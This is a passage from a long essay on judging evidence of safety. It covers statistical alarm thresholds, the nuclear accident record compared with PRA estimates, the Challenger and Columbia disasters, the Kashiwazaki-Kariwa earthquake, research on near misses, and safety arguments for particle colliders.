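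If one of the thousand predictions is flawed, and the flaw has a 50% chance of causing an exceedance, only about 5% of exceedances will come from flaws. Staff who stop the plant for each one will usually be responding to a false alarm, and will probably learn to ignore exceedances.

One remedy is to make each alarm harder to trigger. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole plant near 5%, each quantity may have only a one in 20,000 chance of triggering one. For the vessel, with a standard deviation of 3, that raises the alarm threshold from 47 to about 52. A reading of 50 from gas that really is too hot would then go unnoticed. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but very large errors are much more common in practice than the curve predicts.

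Repeating the ten measurements is usually better. If chance variation between runs caused the high results, each measurement would exceed its range again only 1% of the time, so the staff should expect all ten to fall within range.

The number of exceedances also matters. If 25 quantities exceeded their ranges instead of ten, the ranges as a group would look too narrow, even if none of the 25 was alarming by itself, because chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 times. This assumes that the quantities vary independently, but a single hot day could push many temperatures up together.

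Engineers can also misuse the same arithmetic to dismiss a real problem. Among a thousand readings that follow the bell curve, the largest chance deviation is typically a little over 3 standard deviations, or a reading of about 50 for the vessel. A reading of 60 is far beyond that, so the engineers can't count it as one of the ten they expected.

### Quiet operation and failure

Results inside the range are also evidence, but each one should change confidence only slightly. With the numbers in the table's first row, a result falls inside the range 99.9% of the time if the argument is sound and 90% of the time if it is flawed. One such result lowers the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to 0.09%. It would take about 45 independent results inside the range to cancel one exceedance.

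The imbalance is greater for rare failures. Suppose a company claims that its control system fails once in a billion hours, while a sceptic thinks it fails once in a million. The system runs for 10,000 hours, just over a year. A run without failure is only 1% more probable on the company's figure than on the sceptic's, but a failure is about a thousand times more probable on the sceptic's figure. The company would need almost 7 million hours without a failure, or about 790 years, for equally strong evidence in favour of its figure.

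A simple rule gives the length of quiet operation needed to support a claim. If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−pt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need a run long enough that a system failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3/p

It takes 3,000 hours without an event, about four months, to support a rate below one in a thousand per hour. A rate below one in a billion takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3%.

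Adding together limits from the rule can overstate the risk. Suppose a machine has ten parts, any of which can stop it, and each has run for 1,000 hours without failing. The rule gives each part a limit of 3 failures per 1,000 hours, which adds up to 30 for the machine. But if the parts fail independently, the same data support a limit of 3 for the whole machine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way.

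Makers of civil airliners face a target probability of one in a billion per hour for catastrophic failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that this target isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once.

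They then asked what someone with no useful prior opinion about a system should believe after watching it run without failure. They concluded that after t hours without failure, there is an even chance of another t. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the system run for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Prior belief can shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief rather than from the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has an even chance of lasting a million must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

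Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

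Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the testers had to run the software for 22 times its expected time to the next failure at an early stage, and 70 times at a later one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version depends on a new period of running without failures.

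Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the test results is itself correct. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software, because how much dependability anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

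### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power has a long operating record that includes several failures. Engineers estimate a reactor's safety using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the sequences of faults that could damage the core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the figures into a core damage frequency, in accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

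Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such figures with the record of commercial reactors through 2012. He counted eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald, and three at Fukushima.

| Source of the figure | Core damage accidents per reactor-year | Number expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
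|---|---|---|
| Indian operator, for the Russian VVER at Kudankulam | 1 in 10 million | 0.0015 |
| Westinghouse, for the AP1000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.008 |
| Areva, for the EPR | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.011 |
| Rasmussen report (1975), an early American PRA | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Operating record | 1 in 1,900 | 8 (observed) |

Raju initially treated all accident rates as equally likely, then updated on the accident record. He put the probability that the true rate is as low as the EPR's figure at about 5 in 10^24, but warned against taking the exact number seriously. A defender of PRA would dispute his starting point because it gives very low rates almost no weight, but a different one would hardly make the EPR's figure more credible. Even if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident because a single tsunami caused them, the record is some 70 trillion times more probable at the observed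 rate than at the EPR's.

The obvious objection is that early reactors don't represent later ones. Nobody claimed that Chernobyl was as safe as an EPR, and neither the EPR nor the AP1000 had begun operating when Raju's record ended. The Rasmussen report's estimate is a fairer comparison because it is closer in time to the early reactors, although it covered only American designs. The observed rate is about ten times that estimate and about 740 times the EPR's.

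The reply is weak if "early" refers to when the accidents happened. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* notes that the rate of nuclear events fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl, but that the first years barely affect the cumulative figure because so few reactors were running. In Raju's data, excluding everything up to and including the 1969 accident changes the rate only from one accident per 1,900 reactor-years to about one per 2,100. The reply is stronger if "early" refers to reactor designs, since the Fukushima reactors that melted down in 2011 had been running since the 1970s.

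Raju tested the reply by letting safety improve steadily as the industry gained experience. The probability that the EPR's figure is right rose to about 3 in 10^16, still negligible, and he concluded that safety improvements could not make the PRA results credible even for newer reactors. But he assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. The EPR's makers in effect claim a much larger improvement, so his assumption excludes part of what he set out to test, and a record of old designs alone can't refute a claim about a new one.

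Other researchers have found only modest signs of learning. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database. A study of 216 events, whose abstract appears on the Rising Powers Initiative website, found that accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. A decade without a core melt would not settle whether reactors had become safer, because at Rose and Sweeting's rate, 400 reactors would have about a one in three chance of going ten years without one.

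A single country's record is even weaker evidence. Indian officials had called their safety record impeccable, but by Raju's count India had only 394 reactor-years without a major accident. By the rule of three, this excludes accident rates above about one in 130 reactor-years. If Indian reactors suffered core damage on average once in a thousand reactor-years, they would have had a 67% chance of the same record.

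The record is more informative about PRA as a method, because the new designs' figures come from the same kind of calculation. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju shows that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies another downward bias in the estimate, which arises because analysts assume that the share of initiating events that lead to core damage equals the long-run probability that the protections are unavailable.

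Large losses show a similar gap. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared PRA results with a database of 99 nuclear events and found that PRA underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by about two orders of magnitude. Aviation has had the same problem. Raju cites Boeing's estimate that the 787's batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

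For reactors, the operating record provides a separate basis for estimating the risk if the safety argument is wrong, which is missing for most catastrophes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the EPR's PRA is flawed, and that a flawed PRA would leave it no safer than past reactors. The estimated frequency of core damage is then about one in 19,000 reactor-years, 75 times Areva's figure. If the assessor accepts that the new design is 50 times safer than the record even when its PRA is flawed, the estimate falls to about one in 600,000, still more than twice Areva's figure.

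## Why an unexpected result that did no harm is weak evidence of safety

In the run at 60, the pressure was 50% higher than the vessel's engineers had predicted, and nothing broke. They can infer from this that the plant may be more robust than they thought only if somebody knows how far the system was from harm and that distance didn't depend on luck.

Suppose the engineers have two explanations that fit the reading equally well. Either the gas always gets hotter than the handbook says, so every batch will peak near 60, or the amount of some impurity varies between deliveries, and one batch in ten would burst the vessel. They give each explanation a 50% chance, which puts the chance of a burst at 5% per batch. A run without a burst is certain under the first explanation and 90% likely under the second. Bayes' rule then lowers the chance of the impurity explanation only to 47%, and the chance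 that the next batch bursts the vessel only to 4.7%. Before the run, the engineers would have called a burst almost impossible, so the reading raised their estimate of the danger far more than the intact vessel lowered it. Survival is even weaker evidence of safety from disasters that would leave no one alive to record them.

### The Challenger O-rings

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the stated range for erosion was zero.

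The first warning came in a 1977 test. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that rising pressure would close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring. Erosion happened again in February 1984. By then Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall concluded in its problem report that erosion was no reason to hold back future launches. The expected range of erosion, originally zero, was now 0 to 0.090 inches.

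Erosion exceeded the new range after about a year. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so gas eroded the secondary ring too. Thiokol's calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying again. He then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

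Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, it should also have been suspect for the field joints, which connect the booster's segments. Mulloy replied that the project had found a specific cause. Technicians had checked the nozzle joint for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the joint's protective putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. A check at 200 would always blow through the putty and expose the fault, and technicians were already checking the field joints at that pressure.

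This was a reasonable way to limit the doubt to one kind of joint, but the remedy made another problem worse. Air forced through the putty left holes, which focused hot gas on the rings. The Commission counted one field-joint anomaly in the first nine flights, when technicians used lower pressures. After they raised the pressure to 200 psi, over half the missions had one. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage or gas leakage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. Mulloy and Thiokol knew that the leak check could cause holes.

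### How much margin the rings had

NASA officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on an earlier flight reached only a third of a ring's radius, whereas in an experiment a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, objected that they had misused the term. Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of three allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Erosion was likewise a sign that something was wrong with the joint, and nobody could infer safety from its depth.

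The size of the factor also depended on what people compared. The Commission's hearings and Feynman's appendix contain the figures for at least four comparisons. Depths are in inches unless otherwise stated.

| Erosion | Depth tested | Tested depth divided by erosion |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the radius, seen in flight | One radius (ring failed) | 3 |
| 0.053, the worst seen in a field joint | 0.125 (ring still sealed) | 2.4 |
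| 0.090, the most that Thiokol's model allowed | 0.095 (ring still sealed) | 1.06 |
| 0.171, seen in a nozzle joint | 0.125 (ring still sealed) | 0.7 |

The first two rows compare the test with past damage, so their margins apply to the next flight only if its damage is no worse. The third correctly uses a predicted maximum, but leaves a margin of only about 5%. The model behind that prediction was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and Feynman notes that some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. That uncertainty alone made erosion of 0.180 inches plausible, which is well beyond any depth at which a test had shown a ring to seal.

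The rings also had to seal in the cold. When Thiokol squeezed a ring and then moved the metal away from it, as happens in the joint at ignition, the ring kept contact at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest joint before *Challenger*'s last flight was at 53°F. The joint was at 31°F on the day of the accident, so no earlier flight had tested the rings at that temperature.

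The earlier flights landed safely, but they did provide evidence of danger once somebody compared them by temperature instead of counting them as successes. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission could see the data when it chose the cutoff, and nozzle joints eroded on warm flights too.

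The number of safe Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident was very weak evidence that the Shuttle was safe. Feynman reports that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. All 24 flights before the accident returned safely. That record was almost certain under the managers' estimate, but it also had a 79% chance under the engineers', so the likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was less than 1.3. Feynman compared relying on the record to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

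### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why capable people accepted this evidence, and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw something the design did not allow, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They then judged the next anomaly against that conclusion, and so moved in small steps to a position that nobody would have accepted at the start. In her account, most of them were following NASA's rules, under which a waiver was an ordinary procedure, and were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

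Mulloy's testimony fits this account. He said that under the launch constraint, reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within their "experience base". Each case of damage without an accident extended that base, so the standard became easier to meet as the joints got worse. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that his colleagues had "mistakenly accepted" flying with the problem while they looked for a solution, and that the nozzle failure had changed their position.

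The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really managers exercising power. There is evidence for this too. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned against it, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected their advice. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had written to his company's project director asking to close the O-ring erosion issue, though his team was still looking for a remedy. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it," and testified that the request had come from Marshall.

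Neither explanation covers everyone. NASA's chief engineer testified that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup seal, he would have insisted on a design change immediately. Senior officials apparently never learned of the launch constraint, so they could not have come to accept the deviance as normal. The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, since training engineers to notice a shifting baseline would not help if their managers can overrule them. On either account, the constraint was weak because the manager responsible for getting the boosters ready could waive it himself.

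Feynman found a similar drift in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. By 1986, NASA let turbine blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. NASA defended this by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman agreed that cracks might be only a maintenance problem, as NASA claimed, if they always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anybody knew whether they did.

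### Foam on Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joints. The Shuttle's next fatal accident tested whether NASA had also stopped treating harmless anomalies as evidence of safety. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam weighing under two pounds broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the Shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

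The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. The tank was designed not to shed foam onto the Shuttle, but it had done so since the first flight. NASA's photographs showed foam loss on more than 80% of the missions they covered. Staff repaired the damaged tiles after each landing and came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis but set the deadline after the next two launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

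The foam that hit *Columbia* came from a ramp where a strut meets the tank. The Board knew of six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same place without disaster. Even if those six were typical, they were too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance of catastrophe as high as 39% each time foam came off there. The pieces also varied in size, and chance determined where each one hit.

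During the flight, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The piece of foam was about 400 times the volume of the largest debris used to calibrate the program. Crater predicted that the foam could penetrate the Shuttle's heat protection, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. In July 2003 the Board fired a piece of foam of similar weight at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. One such test before the flight would have been more informative than all the harmless strikes.

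### How people judge near misses

Case histories of disasters can exaggerate how often people misread warnings, because anomalies that engineers correctly dismissed are rarely written about. Experiments avoid this problem. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure were significantly different. Only chance had prevented failure in the near miss, so participants were in effect giving the manager credit for luck.

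In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. The supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper shows that in one experiment, everybody saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

An event that did no harm is at least slight evidence of safety, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible updating on that evidence didn't explain their results. Participants felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, teaching engineers to calculate probabilities correctly may not change what they decide. The choices in the study were simulated, though,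 with no lives at stake.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig threatened by a storm. The abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take more risks. PreventionWeb's account of the research gives the example of a house saved from a mudslide by a chance pattern of trees. The owner could see this as proof that the slope is dangerous or that the house is safe.

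AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a guide for occupational health specialists, says that people who hear that the system coped take substantially fewer precautions than people who hear nothing. People who hear that a disaster nearly happened take about as many precautions as those who hear nothing, so emphasising the danger seems to remove this effect without reversing it.

AIHA calls this research unequivocal, but evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious. Nearly dying under a tractor may teach a farmer more than reading a paragraph teaches a student. But *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study in which people who came through California's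 Loma Prieta earthquake without substantial damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would also do little harm.

Organisations can learn only from near misses that somebody reports. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes an analysis of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. Fewer reports may therefore mean that safety is getting worse. American reactor regulation depends less on how an event turned out. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that people use "near miss" for an event that raises the risk of core damage enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send an inspection team.

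### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007

Sometimes a system is as robust as its survival suggests. On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck close to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a Japanese nuclear plant with seven reactors. At the base of Unit 1, instruments recorded a peak sideways acceleration of 680 gal (gravity is about 980 gal), against a design value of 273. At Unit 2 the peak was 606 gal against a design value of 167. The smallest excess was at Unit 6, where the peak was 322 gal against a design value of 263.

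The four reactors that were running or starting up all shut down automatically, and the cooling systems worked. A transformer caught fire, and a small amount of slightly radioactive water reached the sea. IAEA inspectors visited in August and saw no significant damage to the safety equipment.

This happened because the plant was much stronger than its design acceleration implied. Japanese rules had required the most important structures to withstand three times the steady sideways force set for ordinary buildings, and designers had kept stresses well below the point at which metal deforms permanently. Engineers had also designed the plant to resist shaking, so the earthquake was a more severe version of a load they had planned for. The O-ring design, by contrast, was not based on how a ring would behave while it burned.

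But the engineers could not conclude in August that the margin had held, because a visual inspection can miss small cracks and slightly strained metal. TEPCO, the plant's owner, tested the equipment and calculated the stresses that the recorded motion would have caused in each important component. Where those stresses were below the level that causes permanent deformation and tests found no damage, there was good reason to believe that the component was as strong as before. American rules on restarting a plant after an earthquake also require the operator to show that the plant has no damage that matters for safety.

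TEPCO also had to explain why the shaking was so strong, because the next earthquake might be worse. Investigators found that the earthquake had produced unusually strong seismic waves for its magnitude, and that the rock layers under the plant had amplified them, especially beneath Units 1 to 4. TEPCO raised the design motion at bedrock from 450 gal to 2,300 gal for those units and 1,209 gal for the other three, and strengthened the plant. The first reactor restarted in May 2009, almost 22 months after the earthquake. Three of the seven reactors had still not restarted by March 2011.

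The investigation therefore supported the conclusions that the equipment was stronger than its design value suggested and that the hazard was much greater than anyone had assumed. Somebody who looked only at the intact reactors would have missed the greater hazard and learned only about the equipment's strength. The evidence also applied only to shaking, so it couldn't be used to judge how well backup generators would withstand a flood like the one at Fukushima, another of TEPCO's plants.

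### When survival counts as evidence

An unexpected result that did no harm supports a claim of safety if engineers understand its cause and have measured the margin that remains. They understand the cause if they can predict how large the effect will be under the conditions of the next run. An explanation that only fits past results isn't enough, as the O-ring model showed. Engineers measure the margin by comparing the worst load they can reasonably expect with the system's current strength, including any damage from the event. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa met these conditions for earthquakes only after a long investigation, and the O-rings and the foam never met them.

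The test limits only what surviving an anomaly can prove. It could be too strict if it required an operator to stop for every anomaly that nobody fully explains, because any complex machine produces them and the operator would never run it. An operator may have other grounds for continuing, such as an independent backup or a hazard too small to matter. The turbine blades, for example, could have passed on measurements alone. Feynman notes that the American aviation regulator was considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow, provided that engineers had analysed it with known models and thoroughly tested materials.

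A long record can also support a claim when nobody understands the mechanism, as long as future runs resemble past ones. Thiokol defended its joint partly by citing the similar joint on the Titan rocket. An engineer at another contractor told Mulloy in 1984 that Titans had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure. By the rule of three, a thousand successes limit the failure rate to about three in a thousand per joint. Each Shuttle had six field joints, so the limit on the failure rate per flight was about 1.8%, or one flight in 55. Even this limit was too low for the Shuttle, because its joint bent more under pressure than the Titan's, and the same engineer thought it more likely to fail.

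For the chemical vessel, the engineers could put a temperature probe in the gas and heat an identical vessel until it bursts. Suppose the probe reads 600 kelvin on every run, which explains the pressure of 60, and the heated vessel bursts at a pressure of 90. The margin for a standard batch is then 30 units. A double batch would reach 120, which is above the bursting pressure and so would be unacceptable however many standard batches had run safely.

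## Particle colliders: safety arguments whose premises changed

Engineers can find a vessel's safety margin by heating an identical vessel until it bursts. Physicists have no second Earth to test, so they judge the safety of particle colliders from theory and from what similar collisions have done in nature. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN built near Geneva, is more powerful and collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei. Before each machine started, physicists concluded that it could not destroy the Earth. They still hold that conclusion, although several of its premises have changed.

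### Three feared mechanisms

In 1999 Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the fears about RHIC. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three scenarios. In one, a collision might squeeze matter into a black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that nothing escapes, and the black hole would then swallow the Earth.

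Another concern was vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space has a structure and could exist in different states, as water can be liquid or solid. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The fear that received the most attention concerned strangelets. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, a third kind. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it and release energy. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop it from growing. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and do no harm.

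This could happen at RHIC only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to reach other matter, a collision could make one, and it were negatively charged. Busza and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. One model, fitted to data from weaker machines, gave about one strangelet of a representative size per 10^43 collisions, and another gave one per 2 × 10^27. RHIC was due to make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Those yields were for positively charged strangelets, and negative ones should be rarer because they need more strange quarks.

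Direct searches were much less reassuring than the models. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator had found no strangelets, but this only ruled out rates above about one per billion collisions. RHIC could still have produced 200 strangelets without exceeding that rate.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Nature has been running similar experiments for billions of years. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that cross space at nearly the speed of light, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. If RHIC's collisions could make something dangerous, then natural collisions of the same kind could too. They have happened far more often, and if they had done damage, astronomers should be able to see it. The absence of damage therefore limits the risk from each collision, and multiplying by the number of collisions gives a limit for the machine:

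risk at the collider < collider's collisions / (natural collisions × share that would do visible harm)

Busza and colleagues applied this to the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. They estimated that about 10^28 iron nuclei had struck iron there in five billion years, at energies where strangelets seemed most likely to form. If any dangerous strangelet would have destroyed the Moon, its survival would limit the risk at RHIC to 2 × 10^11 divided by 10^28, or 2 in 10^17.

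Not every strangelet created by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would have survived. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus there, most of what comes out keeps moving forward at great speed, and a fast strangelet would break up as it passed through the soil. In a collider, the two beams have opposite momentum, which largely cancels, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. The formula in the 1999 report gives a typical dangerous strangelet about a 17% chance of stopping intact if it is moving at a tenth of the speed of light, and about a 3 in 10^24 chance at half the speed of light.

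The Moon can therefore provide evidence only about strangelets that emerged slowly. Busza and colleagues assumed that some would, and that as few as one in ten million would survive, which weakens the limit to 2 in 10 billion. The limit weakens much further if iron is a poor substitute for gold, or if only collisions at RHIC's full energy count. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) calculates the limits that follow from each assumption, before and after the report's revision.

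| Natural collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Limit on the risk over ten years, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The last row is the closest match to the real experiment.

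Three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, avoided the problem of speed. They assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, so that none made on the Moon would survive. Then they considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions are head-on between nuclei of similar energy, as in a collider, and their products are slow. A slow strangelet would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would later destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From that rate, they derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk from RHIC's ten years of operation.

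Vacuum decay doesn't raise this difficulty, because the new state would spread no matter how fast the collision's products were moving. Busza and colleagues could therefore count every collision close enough for its effects to have reached the Earth. Their formula gives about 10^35 collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energy.

### What the limits allowed

Kent objected to the way both groups described these numbers. Busza and colleagues had written that limits of 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". When the possible loss is everyone alive, a limit of 2 in 100 million still allows an expected 120 deaths, and the weakest limit in the revised report allows 60,000. Dar and colleagues had said that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a permitted risk of 1 in 50 million, so the limit is consistent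 with RHIC probably destroying the Earth during that time.

Kent stresses that these are upper limits and that the true risk could be zero. So 120 is the largest expected loss consistent with the supernova evidence, if its assumptions hold, and not a forecast. But a regulator who relies on a limit has to ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable. Kent compared the limit with policy on radiation hazards and concluded that consistency would require a risk below about 10^-15 per year, even for somebody who tolerates risk well and gives future generations no weight. The supernova limit is about two million times higher.

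After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The revised *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* still claims strong empirical evidence against dangerous strangelets, but its safety case now rests on the theoretical arguments, which the first version had also called sufficient by themselves. Kent accepts that this may be defensible but points out that the laboratory publicised a different argument. He understood that the American government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

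The limits also depend on physics that nobody has tested. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways the limits could fail. Strangelets might last long enough to reach the wall of a collider but not to drift into a star. They might turn into something harmless when they met hydrogen, which fills space, but grow when they met heavier nuclei. Even a positively charged strangelet might be dangerous inside the Sun, where gravity would force nuclei against it, so Kent suggested taking care with spacecraft that reuse parts of old detectors.

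None of these possibilities is likely, and Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. But anyone who quotes a limit of 2 in a million needs at least that much confidence in every assumption behind it, because the chance that an argument is flawed can matter more than the risk it reports. Kent found that neither group had addressed this carefully. His objections do not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets, so RHIC's safety case depends mainly on those arguments.

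### Observer selection

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that some of the evidence from survival was biased. If vacuum decay had destroyed 999 of a thousand regions of space, people in the remaining region would see no vacuum decay in their past, just as they would if it were impossible. They couldn't learn from this record that they had been safe, because nobody could have survived to see a different one.

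To close this gap, which Ord and colleagues say went unnoticed for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If natural catastrophes of this kind were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached their region. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years, and a collider adds very few collisions to those that nature already produces.

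The bias is strongest for vacuum decay, which would leave nobody to observe it. It does not apply to distant supernovae, because people on Earth would survive to see a strangelet destroy a distant star. The Moon is an intermediate case, because observers might not survive its destruction.

### Three arguments about black holes

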